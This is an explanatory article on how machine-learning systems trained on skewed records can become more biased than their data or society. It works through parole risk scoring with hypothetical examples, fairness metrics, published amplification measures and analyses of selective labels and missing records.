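# When AI systems trained on skewed data become more biased than society: the evidence, with parole and legal decisions as the example

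## What the terms mean and how a parole score is made

A machine-learning system finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Those examples never represent society exactly. Police records cover the people police arrested, and web pages cover what people chose to write about. A system trained on skewed examples can repeat the skew. Under some conditions, its outputs differ between groups by more than its training data do, which researchers call bias amplification. Parole is a good place to study the problem because some parole boards publish the rules they use to score prisoners.

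Parole is the release of a prisoner before the full sentence ends, on conditions and under supervision. Kaeble (2026), in *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024*, counted 663,800 adults on parole at the end of 2024, or about one US adult in 404. The count includes federal supervised release, which a judge orders at sentencing, so parole boards chose to release only some of these people. Among those who left parole that year for a known reason, 62% had completed their term and 29% went back to prison or jail. Where release is discretionary, a parole board decides, often with the help of a risk assessment tool, which is a formula or model that scores a person's chance of rearrest or return to prison.

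### One applicant, from records to decision

Hale, a hypothetical 34-year-old serving a sentence for burglary in Nevada, has a parole hearing next month. The Nevada Board of Parole Commissioners' *Nevada Parole Recidivism Risk & Crime Severity Guidelines* (2023) list twelve items and the points for each. Many of the answers come from the pre-sentence investigation, a report on the defendant's life and record that officials prepare for the sentencing court. Others, such as custody level and disciplinary findings, come from prison files.

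| Item | Hale's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first arrest | 18 | 2 |
| Earlier probation or parole revocations | One | 2 |
| Employment before the offence | Part-time | 1 |
| Property convictions | Burglary | 2 |
| Drug or alcohol abuse | One arrest for possession | 2 |
| Education or programmes completed in prison | Welding course | −1 |
| Sex, earlier felonies, current age, gang membership, recent prison offences, custody level | Male, one felony, 34, none, none, medium | 0 |
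| Total | | 8 |

Some of these points depend on what police did as well as what Hale did. The age item counts a first arrest whether or not a conviction followed, and an arrest for possession adds two points even if the person denies using drugs. A second man might have the same conduct, but police first arrested him at 24 and never for drugs, though his file mentions some drug use. He would get no points for age at first arrest and one for drugs, for a total of 5.

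Tools of this kind usually base their points on earlier prisoners whose outcomes the state has already recorded. Georgia's records, which the US government's National Institute of Justice released to contestants in its 2021 *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, show how a developer can fit a score to such cases. The file covers more than 25,000 people who left Georgia prisons on discretionary parole between 2013 and 2015. Each person has a row, with 48 columns for details such as age group, home area, education, prior arrests by type of charge, prior revocations and drug tests. The label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, is whether the person was arrested again for a felony or misdemeanour within three years of starting supervision.

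Contestants received the outcomes for 70% of the people and had to forecast the rest. Logistic regression is one common way to do this. A computer gives each column a weight, multiplies each of a person's entries by its column's weight and adds up the results. It then converts the sum z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). It compares these probabilities with what happened to the 70% and adjusts the weights until the fit stops improving.

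The Institute scored the forecasts by their average squared distance from the outcome, counting a rearrest as 1 and no rearrest as 0. A forecast of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the sum of errors if police rearrest the person and 0.49 if they do not. Some tools, such as Nevada's sheet, use whole-number points instead of fractional weights. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that such simple models make it easier to see how changing one answer would alter the result.

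The Georgia file has two problems as a basis for scoring Hale. Sixteen of its columns describe life under supervision, such as missed appointments and days employed, which a parole board cannot know at a hearing. The file also includes only people who were released. Nobody can observe whether a prisoner who was denied parole would have been rearrested if released, a problem known as selective labels.

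A total score is turned into a category by a decision threshold, the score above which a person counts as high risk. The data do not determine where the threshold lies. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*, agencies have relatively little empirical guidance on cut-off points and should consider how many high-risk people they have the resources to supervise. Texas has its own list of items, and under the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines*, a man with six points is rated moderate risk and a man with seven is rated high risk. For a crime of moderate severity, that one-point difference moves him from 5 to 3 on a seven-step scale on which 7 marks the best prospects.

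Suppose Hale's eight points put him at moderate risk in Nevada, and his crime counts as "High" in severity. Under the Nevada Administrative Code's *Determination of whether to grant parole*, as it stood in December 2024, the board would then weigh further factors. The initial assessment would be to deny parole if he were at high risk, and to release him at the first or second hearing if he were at low risk, as the man with five points might be.

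This assessment does not bind the board. Section 213.560 of the Nevada Administrative Code lets the board depart from it if it gives reasons, and Texas panels may also vote outside their guidelines. In *Kemp v. The State of Nevada Board of Parole* (2026, FindLaw), Charles Kemp was 65 and had served 32 years. The board had assessed him as a low risk to reoffend but refused him parole, citing a criminal record that had grown more serious over time. The Nevada Court of Appeals let the refusal stand. It saw no contradiction, because the risk items do not measure whether a person's crimes have escalated.

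The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency, gives a more general reason for this discretion: the tools support conclusions about groups of people with the same characteristics, but a board has to decide about one person.

### Where the records can go wrong

Sampling bias arises when some people or cases are more likely than others to enter the data, so that the data misrepresent the population. Which population matters depends on how the data will be used. According to the National Institute of Justice, Black people made up 13% of the US population and 37% of people on parole at the end of 2018. Parole records are therefore a poor sample of the country, but they could still be a fair sample of future parolees. Mitchell and colleagues' test is whether the sample represents the people to whom the model will apply. The Georgia file fails this test for Hispanic people. It originally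 had fewer than 500 of them, and the published version contains only the categories Black and White, to protect identities. A developer who fits a formula to the published file cannot use it to check separately how well the formula works for Hispanic applicants.

Even a complete sample can have a different fault. The board wants to know whether Hale will commit another crime, but no file records whether earlier prisoners did. Rearrest is therefore used as a proxy label, meaning a recorded outcome that stands in for one nobody can observe. Police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest people who committed none. If they miss fewer crimes in one group than in another, the records will make that group look more criminal even if both groups behave the same way.

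Arrests are also used as predictors. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), call errors in the outcome "label bias" and errors in the predictors "feature bias", and they consider feature bias much easier to correct. Suppose police arrest teenagers in one group for behaviour they overlook in another. An early arrest is then a weaker sign of later crime in the heavily policed group. A model trained on accurate outcomes and group membership can learn this and give early arrests less weight for that group. If the outcomes are wrong, the model has no accurate data from which to learn the correction.

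### Base rate, false positive rate and calibration

The statistics researchers use to describe a tool are easiest to understand through a small example. In this one, 200 people left prison on parole two years ago, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. A tool classed each of them as high or low risk at release.

| Risk class and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 15 | 30 |
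| High risk, not rearrested | 10 | 20 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 15 | 10 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is how often the recorded outcome occurs in a group. In group A, police rearrested 15 + 15 = 30 people out of 100, a base rate of 30%. In group B, they rearrested 30 + 10 = 40 out of 100, a base rate of 40%.

Among people who were not rearrested, the false positive rate is the share whom the tool had classed as high risk. In group A, 10 of the 70 people who were not rearrested had a high-risk label, or 14%. In group B, 20 of 60 did, or 33%. People in group B who were not rearrested were therefore more than twice as likely to have a high-risk label as their counterparts in group A.

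A tool is calibrated if people given the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. In this example, 15 of the 25 people labelled high-risk in group A were rearrested, as were 30 of the 50 in group B, a rate of 60% in both groups. Among people labelled low-risk, 15 of 75 in group A and 10 of 50 in group B were rearrested, or 20% in both. The tool is therefore calibrated, and a board member could read a high-risk label the same way for either group.

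Both descriptions are correct. The tool's labels predict reoffending equally well in both groups, but among people who stay out of trouble, it burdens one group much more often than the other. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) set off a dispute of this kind when it reported unequal false positives by race in COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Florida.

### Three comparisons

"More biased" can be measured against three possible baselines, and studies do not always make clear which one they use.

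Comparing the data with society shows whether differences between groups are larger in the records than in the population. This requires a population benchmark, which is an outside measurement such as a census or labour survey. Comparing the model with its data shows whether differences between groups are larger in the outputs than in the training records. If they are, this is called bias amplification. Comparing the model with the human decision-maker means comparing its results with those of the officials it would advise or replace.

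The 200 parolees can illustrate all three, with two more assumptions. Suppose 45 people in each group actually committed a new crime, although no real study has a complete count of such people. Suppose also that a board reading the same 200 files without a score would have refused parole to 30 people in group A and 65 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed a new crime (society) | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
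| Rearrested (data) | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Classed as high risk (model) | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| Refused parole without a score (board) | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

The data are more biased than society, because conduct is the same in both groups but police caught a larger share of the offenders in group B. The model is more biased than the data, because it widens a gap of 10 points to 25. But it is less biased than the parole board. If the state refused parole to exactly the people labelled high-risk, 15 fewer people in group B and 5 fewer in group A would stay in prison than under the board's own judgement. The tool therefore amplifies the bias in its data but would reduce the bias in parole decisions.

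Much of the widening in this example comes from the threshold. If the tool reported probabilities, 60% for one class and 20% for the other, the average forecast would be 30% in group A and 40% in group B, the same as the rearrest rates. Turning those probabilities into two labels widened the gap from 10 points to 25. The choice of measure also matters, since comparing the groups on calibration would have shown no gap.

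Real studies rarely have all four rows. The society row is usually missing for crime, because recorded offending depends on who gets caught. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, compare model with data by trying to separate the racial bias already in the COMPAS data from the bias that a model adds. Comparing a model with people is also complicated, because officials can ignore a score. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, described in the review *Man and machine* (2026), participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A tool's scores may therefore differ a good deal from the decisions that follow, so it is often more useful to compare a board that sees the scores with one that does not.

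Bias here means a measured difference between groups. Measurement alone cannot determine whether a difference is unjust. Nevada takes a point off women's risk scores. Texas rates a man with seven points as high risk and a woman with seven as moderate, after a 2012 study concluded that the sexes needed separate scales. People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether such adjustments are corrections that make the scores more accurate or unequal treatment by sex. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even a perfect record of who committed crimes would reflect how a society defines crime, so data can be free of statistical error and still record conditions that a decision-maker has reason to object to.

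### How a language model differs from a risk score

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are large neural networks that learn from text. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous pretraining corpus of web pages, books and other writing. A training program adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks that a person or a program can grade.

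A tool fitted to the Georgia file predicts one outcome from a few dozen columns. A language model has no column for prior arrests, and pretraining does not specifically train it to forecast rearrest. If someone describes Hale to it and asks whether he should go free, it generates an answer word by word, using patterns from its training text about burglars, prisons, welding courses and many other subjects.

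The skews in the Georgia file come from whom police arrested, whom the board released and which rows the state left out. Those in a language model come from who writes online, which books libraries digitised and how reporters describe defendants, and post-training can shrink the resulting differences or add new ones. Evidence about one kind of system therefore does not automatically apply to the other. A finding that web text links some names with crime is little help in estimating false positives among Georgia parolees, and a well-calibrated parole score is no evidence that a chatbot would judge the same applicants evenly. Mathematical results apply more broadly, because a proof about learning from skewed examples covers any system that meets its assumptions.

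## Mathematical analyses of how learning can widen a gap between groups

Even when a model's probabilities are exactly right, converting them into two labels can widen a gap between groups. This conversion caused much of the widening in the example of the 200 parolees.

### How a threshold widens a gap

Suppose police rearrest 45% of group A and 55% of group B within two years of release, and a model has no information about anyone except their group. It gives every member of group A a 45% probability of rearrest and every member of group B a 55% probability. A threshold of 50% then labels everyone in group B high-risk and no one in group A, which turns a 10-point gap in the records into a 100-point gap in the labels.

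This happens even when the model is trained correctly. The labels are correct for 55 of every 100 people in each group, and no other rule does better with the same information. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) restates the general result that a classifier must predict the more likely outcome in each group to make the fewest errors. An agency could keep the gap at 10 points by giving high-risk labels at random to 45% of group A and 55% of group B, but accuracy would drop to 50.5%. If the model instead reports the probabilities, 45% and 55%, the gap stays at 10 points, no accuracy is lost, and board members can see how small the difference is.

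The result changes when the model has information about individuals. Suppose its data also show whether each person has had parole revoked before. In both groups, this is true of 80% of the people whom police later rearrest and 20% of the others.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation, rearrested | 36 | 44 |
| Revocation, not rearrested | 11 | 9 |
| No revocation, rearrested | 9 | 11 |
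| No revocation, not rearrested | 44 | 36 |
| Rearrest rate with a revocation | 77% | 83% |
| Rearrest rate without one | 17% | 23% |

The 50% threshold now gives a high-risk label to everyone with a revocation, 47 people in group A and 53 in group B. The gap is 6 points, compared with 10 in the records. Group membership no longer changes anyone's label, because the revocation outweighs it. The item also misclassifies a fifth of people in each direction, which brings the groups' totals closer together.

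Most evidence is more finely graded than a yes-or-no item, and then group membership can decide the borderline cases. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for this. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve among people who have the outcome and another bell curve of the same width among people who do not. D is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and p is the share of people with the commoner outcome. The most accurate classifier predicts the commoner outcome too often, by this amount:

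B = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In group B the commoner outcome is rearrest, and in group A it is no rearrest, so p is 0.55 for both. Applying the formula to each group gives these results:

| Distance D | High risk, group A | High risk, group B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no individual information) | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 55% |
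| 0.5 | 34% | 66% | 32 points | 61% |
| 1 | 41% | 59% | 18 points | 69% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 12 points | 84% |

The gap shrinks towards 10 points as the evidence improves. It stays above 10 because the groups face different cut-offs. A person whose score lies midway between the two averages gets a high-risk label in group B and a low-risk label in group A. Leaving group membership out of the model may not prevent this, since another variable, such as home area, can carry much of the same information.

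Something similar can happen with real data. In a public dataset on drug use, 78% of people had the more common outcome, but Leino and colleagues' classifier predicted it for about 90%. They show that when a classifier is already as accurate as the data allow, any method of removing such an excess makes it less accurate.

The mechanism also depends on where the threshold lies. In the first case, a threshold of 40% would class everybody as high-risk and a threshold of 60% would class nobody as high-risk, so either would remove the gap. In practice, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reduced measured amplification in an image-labelling system from 0.040 to 0.001 by changing only a threshold.

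Reporting probabilities instead of top predictions does not fully remove amplification, because the probabilities may be wrong. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) found average amplification of 3.2 points in an image model's probabilities, compared with 9.7 points in its top predictions.

### A measure with a direction

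To compare systems, researchers need a single number for amplification. Wang and Russakovsky proposed a measure with two versions. One covers cases where a person's group affects the predicted outcome, and the other covers cases where the outcome affects the predicted group. The first version is:

BiasAmp(A→T) = 1/(|A| × |T|) × Σ ( y_at × Δ_at + (1 − y_at) × (−Δ_at) )

y_at = 1 if the share of people who are in group a and also have outcome t is larger than the share in group a times the share with outcome t, and 0 otherwise

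Δ_at = P(T̂_t = 1 | A_a = 1) − P(T_t = 1 | A_a = 1)

|A| is the number of groups and |T| the number of outcomes under study. The sum Σ runs over every pairing of a group a with an outcome t. A_a = 1 means that a person belongs to group a, T_t = 1 means that the person has outcome t in the data, and T̂_t = 1 means that the model predicts that outcome. P is a probability, and the upright bar means "among people with". The difference Δ_at is therefore the predicted rate of the outcome in the group minus the recorded rate. The product of the two separate shares is what the data would show if group and outcome were unrelated, so the switch y_at is 1 when they occur together more often than that. When it is 0, the formula reverses the sign of Δ_at, so that lowering an already low rate also counts as amplification.

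The 200 parolees, with rearrest as the only outcome, give the following values:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 200 who are in the group and rearrested | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Share expected if group and rearrest were unrelated | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Switch y | 0 | 1 |
| Recorded rearrest rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicted high-risk rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Difference Δ | −0.05 | +0.10 |
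| Contribution to the sum | +0.05 | +0.10 |

The contributions add up to 0.15, and dividing by two (two groups times one outcome) gives 0.075. With this many groups and outcomes, the measure is half the widening of the gap, which here is 15 points. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) notes that a negative value would mean the model dampens the difference in the data.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated exam scoring, shows how a model's errors produce such widening. In group B, the tool wrongly labelled 20 of 100 people high-risk and 10 low-risk, which raised the high-risk total by 10. In group A, it wrongly labelled 10 of 100 people high-risk and 15 low-risk, which lowered the total by 5. Together, these errors widened the gap between the groups by 15 points.

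The second version, BiasAmp(T→A), swaps the roles of group and outcome. Among people with the outcome, its Δ is the share the model assigns to the group minus the share who belong to it. It applies only to systems that predict a person's group, such as an image captioner that writes "man" or "woman". Nevada's parole sheet does not predict anyone's group, so only the first version applies to it.

A model's errors in predicting objects and its errors in predicting gender call for different repairs, but a measure that Zhao and colleagues published in 2017 could not distinguish them. In one image collection, men made up 70% of the people in pictures with keyboards but 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men and predicted "man" too often in pictures with keyboards, so the gender predictor needed repair.

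The 2017 measure could also give the wrong result when one group was larger than the other. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's examples, recast in parole terms, police rearrested 30 of the 90 people in the larger group and 20 of the 30 in the smaller group. The 2017 measure linked rearrest with the larger group because that group supplied 30 of the 50 rearrests, although its rearrest rate was half as high. If a model labels everyone in the smaller group high-risk and nobody in the larger group, the gap between the groups grows from 33 percentage points to 100. The 2017 measure returns −0.6, which would indicate less bias, while the directional measure returns +0.33. The 2017 measure also ignored groups in which an outcome was unusually rare, so it could miss a model that made the outcome rarer still.

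The directional measure can also miss a gap that the model creates. If both groups have a recorded rate of 40% and the model predicts 30% for one and 50% for the other, y is 0 for both groups and their contributions cancel, so the measure is zero despite the new 20-point gap. *DPA* (2024) proposes an alternative that uses a second model to test how well group membership predicts the outcome, first in the data and then in the predictions.

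Whether a model appears to amplify or reduce a gap also depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations and compared the same outputs with several baselines. Amplification in the direction from occupation to pronoun was +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against Wikipedia text and −0.125, a reduction, against 2016 US labour statistics.

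For risk prediction, Wang and Russakovsky advise against using a low bias amplification score as evidence of fairness. A model that exactly matches arrest records scores zero even if the police arrested people unevenly. COMPAS scored close to zero at almost every threshold, despite its large gap in false positive rates.

### Why few examples from a group mean larger errors

The threshold mechanism can operate even when a model's probabilities are perfect. Probabilities are also likely to be less accurate for a group with few training examples. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's average error into three parts: error from which examples happened to enter the training data, error from the model's systematic misfit, and error that no model could remove without more information about each person.

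The size of the first part depends heavily on the number of examples. Suppose the true rearrest rate in a group is 40%. An estimate from 2,500 people will typically be wrong by about 1 percentage point, and an estimate from 25 people by about 10. In roughly 15% of samples of 25 people, police will have rearrested a majority. A model with a 50% threshold and no other information would then classify the entire group as high-risk. In other samples the estimate would be too low, so this kind of error does not consistently work against the small group.

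Regularisation is a common way to control such noise, but its errors have a consistent direction. It penalises large weights to discourage a model from fitting accidents in the data. Suppose the majority's rearrest rate is 40%, a small group's is 20%, and the model can adjust its forecast for the small group with a penalty of 100 times the square of the adjustment. The best adjustment is then the observed difference multiplied by n/(n + 100), where n is the number of people in the small group. With 2,500 people, the forecast is 21%. With 25 people, it is 36%, which greatly overstates the group's risk. If the group's true rate were higher than the majority's, the same penalty would understate its risk and narrow the gap in forecasts. Regularisation therefore makes forecasts for a small group less accurate whenever its pattern differs from the majority's, but whether its members gain or lose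 depends on the direction of the difference.

*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) describes the same problem in models that estimate how much a treatment helps each person. Errors that cancel across the whole dataset may not cancel within each group, particularly when the model uses regularisation and the groups differ in size.

Limited model capacity has a similar effect. Suppose a model is so simple that it must give everyone the same forecast. If 95% of the people in its training data come from a group with a 40% rearrest rate and 5% from a group with a 20% rate, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 39%. That is 1 point too low for the majority and 19 points too high for the minority. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this aggregation bias, which occurs when one model is used for everyone although the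 link between features and outcome differs between groups.

Training on average error makes both problems worse for a rare group. Wang and colleagues show that a group's influence on each weight update is proportional to its share of the examples. In their exam data, high-scoring answers by students still learning English made up less than 1% of all answers, so they had almost no influence on the boundary the model learned for a high score.

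A small sample can also distort how a model weighs weak clues. Leino and colleagues simulated data in which both outcomes were equally common but most of the weak clues pointed to one of them. With few training examples, logistic regression gave the weak clues too much weight and over-predicted that outcome. The excess shrank with more examples. Unlike the excess that comes from a threshold, this one can often be removed without losing accuracy by dropping some of the weak clues.

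Training a separate model for each group may seem the obvious solution, but it throws away information that the groups share. When Chen and colleagues tried it in preliminary tests, errors rose for both groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the trade-off with a formula for a group's error:

error ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ and τ determine how much each kind of data matters, and p and q determine how quickly more examples help. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the model has. If two groups differ only in their average level, the first term is small, because the model needs the group's own examples only to estimate that level. If they differ in how features relate to the outcome, the group's own examples matter more.

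If the formula's constants are equal across groups and p is 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training examples to minimize the population's average error. The extra examples improve forecasts for the small group more than the lost examples harm forecasts for the majority. However, when Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, the constants often differed between groups, and they warn against reading the estimates too literally.

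Group size alone is also a poor guide to error. In US income data, Chen and colleagues reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners the model classed as low earners) by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000. Yet they estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

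### One joint model compared with separate models

A small group may fare badly for these reasons, but a gap can also grow when the groups are equally large. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared a model trained on both groups with separate models trained on each. If the outcome is harder to predict in one group, even the separate models will have unequal errors. Bell and Sagun define amplification as a larger gap in errors under the joint model than under the separate models. This differs from measuring amplification by comparing high-risk labels with recorded rearrests.

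In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a mathematical theory. Each person in their model belongs to one of two groups and has d numerical features, which follow bell curves. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The groups may differ in size, in the spread of their features, in the true weights and in the amount of noise.

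The learner uses ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. To study model size, Subramonian and colleagues add a random projection, a table of random numbers that ties the d weights to m adjustable parameters. This makes the model a simplified neural network with one hidden layer, and m represents its size. The ratio φ = d/n is the number of features per training example, and ψ = m/n is the number of parameters per training example. The formulas become exact as d, m and n all grow without limit while these ratios stay fixed.

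The theory compares three quantities:

- The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the difference between the two groups' errors when each group has its own model.
- The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the same difference under one joint model.
- The amplification (ADD) is ODD divided by EDD, and a value above 1 means that joint training has widened the difference.

If separate models have errors of 0.2 and 0.3 and the joint model has errors of 0.25 and 0.5, the EDD is 0.1, the ODD is 0.25 and the amplification is 2.5.

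The theory shows that amplification can occur even when each group supplies exactly half the data. One reason is that a group whose features vary more has more influence on the fit. Suppose there is one feature and unlimited data, the feature has a variance of 2 in the first group and 1 in the second, and the true weights are 1 and 4. Separate models would learn the true weights, leaving no avoidable error in either group. A joint model must use one weight for both groups, and the weight with the smallest average error is 2, which is closer to the first group's true weight. The avoidable error is then 2 × (2 − 1)² = 2 in the first group and 1 × (4 − 2)² = 4 in the second, a gap that separate training would not produce.

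Model size also matters when data are limited. A model with about as many parameters as training examples can only just fit every example, including its noise, and its forecasts for new people become erratic. If the data have more features than examples, amplification peaks at this point, where ψ, the ratio of parameters to total training examples, is 1. Separate models reach it at ψ = 0.5 because each trains on half the data. Their errors are then especially unequal, and the joint model reduces the difference. When features outnumber examples, amplification remains in very large models and is strongest when the number of features is close to the number of examples.

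A conventional parole dataset is far from that region. Georgia's dataset has 48 columns and roughly 18,000 people with known outcomes, so φ is about 0.003. A model that uses the text of case files could come much closer. Chen and colleagues' intensive-care model used the frequencies of 10,000 words from the notes of about 13,000 patients, so its φ is about 0.77. The compromise between different true weights can matter in either setting.

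The strength of the regularisation penalty also changes the result. For φ = 0.75, Subramonian and colleagues found that models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the difference, and more so as the penalty weakened, while models with fewer parameters than examples generally reduced it. A very strong penalty brought the amplification close to 1 in both cases, because it stops any model from using the features, so joint and separate models fail in the same way. The groups can still have unequal errors when the amplification is 1.

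Joint training can also help the group with worse records. If both groups follow the same pattern but one has noisier outcomes, a separate model for that group learns only from those noisy records, while a joint model also learns from the other group's cleaner records. Subramonian and colleagues confirmed this prediction in a test with coloured images of digits.

### What the assumptions leave out

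The theory assumes features that roughly follow bell curves, no missing entries and nearly complete knowledge of who belongs to which group, but prison files contain many yes-or-no items and gaps. The simplified network also has no nonlinear steps, so larger networks may amplify differences in ways the formulas do not cover. To apply the theory, a developer would need good estimates of how each group's features vary and how noisy its outcomes are, which are hardest to get for a small group. *Bias-inducing geometries* (2022) analyses another solvable model, in which groups can also differ in the rule linking features to outcomes, but it too relies on artificial data with a known structure.

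No existing theory lets a developer predict from a real dataset how biased the finished model will be. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of the training process, observes that practitioners still measure bias once a model is built and then try to correct it by trial and error. The threshold calculation comes closest to a usable forecast, but it requires accurate probabilities for each group and a known threshold.

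All of these analyses also assume that each recorded outcome is correct apart from random error and that everyone in the training data has one. Selective labels and uneven policing violate both assumptions in parole files, and collecting more records of the same kind corrects neither problem.

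## Mathematical analyses of missing people, missing outcomes and biased labels

A parole dataset can misrepresent a group's risk because some members of the group are missing, because outcomes are missing for people the board kept in prison, or because the recorded outcomes are wrong. Some of these defects can make a model overestimate the group's risk and others can make it underestimate it, so knowing that the data are biased is not enough to predict the direction of the model's error.

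### When missing people matter

Suppose a state loses half its files on group B at random. Among people with the same record, the share rearrested will be about the same in the surviving files as in the lost ones. A model flexible enough to fit each group's pattern will make noisier forecasts for group B, but not systematically higher or lower ones. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, point out that if the same rule is best for both groups, a developer could learn it from group A alone. Random loss does harm mainly through small samples, regularisation and models too simple to fit both groups.

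The result changes if the chance of losing a file depends on the outcome. Suppose that, in both groups, police rearrest a third of parolees with a good prison record and two thirds of those with a poor one. An agency then destroys two thirds of its files on group B members who finished parole without a rearrest, but keeps the files on everyone who was rearrested.

| Group and prison record | Not rearrested | Rearrested | Rearrest rate |
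|---|---|---|---|
| A, good record | 180 | 90 | 33% |
| A, poor record | 90 | 180 | 67% |
| B, good record, all files | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| B, good record, surviving files | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| B, poor record, all files | 30 | 60 | 67% |
| B, poor record, surviving files | 10 | 60 | 86% |

A model trained on the surviving files, with a threshold of 50%, classifies people in group A with good records as low risk and everyone in group B as high risk. A larger archive would not help if the agency kept destroying files at the same rates.

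The numbers follow an example by Blum and Stangl, who also show that the error depends on how well a person's record predicts the outcome. If nobody with a good record were ever rearrested, the remaining files for such people would still show only successes, and a model with enough data would learn the right rule.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula for the distortion. If s is a person's true chance of success, the chance that appears in the surviving files is:

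s / (s + c × (1 − s))

Here c is the share of rearrest files that survive divided by the share of success files that survive, which is 3 in the example. A true 67% chance of success therefore appears as 40%. The formula never changes the order of people within a group, so the model still ranks group B's members correctly. Errors arise when their scores are compared with a fixed threshold or with group A's scores.

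### Missing outcomes and bias reversal

Selective labels are a different problem, because the file may include every prisoner but record outcomes only for those the board released. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) analyses what a model learns from such data when the official who made the decisions was prejudiced. Its main example is a police officer deciding whom to search.

In their model, X stands for characteristics that the officer records, such as age and location, and U for things the officer notices but does not record, such as behaviour. R is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. The officer searches someone when:

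P(Y = 1 | X, U, R) ≥ c − τ × R

The cost of a search is c, and τ measures prejudice. The larger τ is, the less suspicion the officer needs before searching an African American. A developer sees Y only for people the officer searched and trains a model to predict Y from X and R.

Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the officer searches those who seem most suspicious. These searches find contraband more often than random searches of the same group would, so the model overestimates the group's risk. As τ rises, the officer searches more African Americans on weak suspicion and finds contraband in a smaller share of those searches, so the overestimate shrinks for African Americans. It stays the same for white people. If the officer searches every African American, the overestimate for African Americans disappears.

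In bias reversal, the more prejudiced an officer is against a group, the more favourable the model becomes to that group. This requires that outcomes exist only for selected people, that the officer holds one group to a different threshold, and that the officer uses unrecorded information that helps predict the outcome. The proof also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct.

A prejudiced parole board leaves fewer recorded outcomes for the group it treats harshly, whereas a prejudiced officer creates more. Rambachan and Roth show, using the example of hiring, that the result still holds when prejudice reduces the number of outcomes. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires only the strongest of them, so a model trained on employees' performance predicts that Black applicants will do well.

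A hypothetical parole board reviews two groups of 100 prisoners whose files look identical. In each group, half are low risk, with a 20% chance of rearrest, and half are high risk, with a 60% chance. Only the board can tell them apart, from interviews it does not record. It releases everyone in group A but only the low-risk half of group B. Police then rearrest 40 of the 100 released from group A and 10 of the 50 released from group B.

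The recorded rearrest rates are 40% for group A and 20% for group B, so a model trained on them favours group B. If the state released everyone with a forecast below 30%, it would release all of group B and none of group A, although the two groups are equally risky. The model reverses the board's bias only because its forecast for group B is too low, since police would rearrest 40% of the group if the board released them all.

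The result depends heavily on how the developer treats the 50 people whom the board refused.

| Developer's choice | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rearrest rate if the board released everyone | 40% | 40% |
| Leave out the people refused | 40% | 20% |
| Count them as not rearrested | 40% | 10% |
| Count them as rearrested | 40% | 60% |
| Predict the board's refusals instead of rearrests | 0% | 50% |

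In the last row, the label is the board's own past decision. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model trained on such a label reproduces the official's bias, because harsher treatment of a group directly raises the rate the model learns for that group. A threshold can then widen the gap between groups.

They also find inherited bias when a developer enters a zero, meaning "no contraband", for everyone the police did not search. The group that police search less then looks more innocent than it is. In parole data a zero means "no rearrest", so the same shortcut makes the group that the board refuses most often look safest. A model would inherit the board's harshness if the developer instead counted refused prisoners as failures. Researchers who studied parole decisions in New York also had to decide how to handle people the board had not released.

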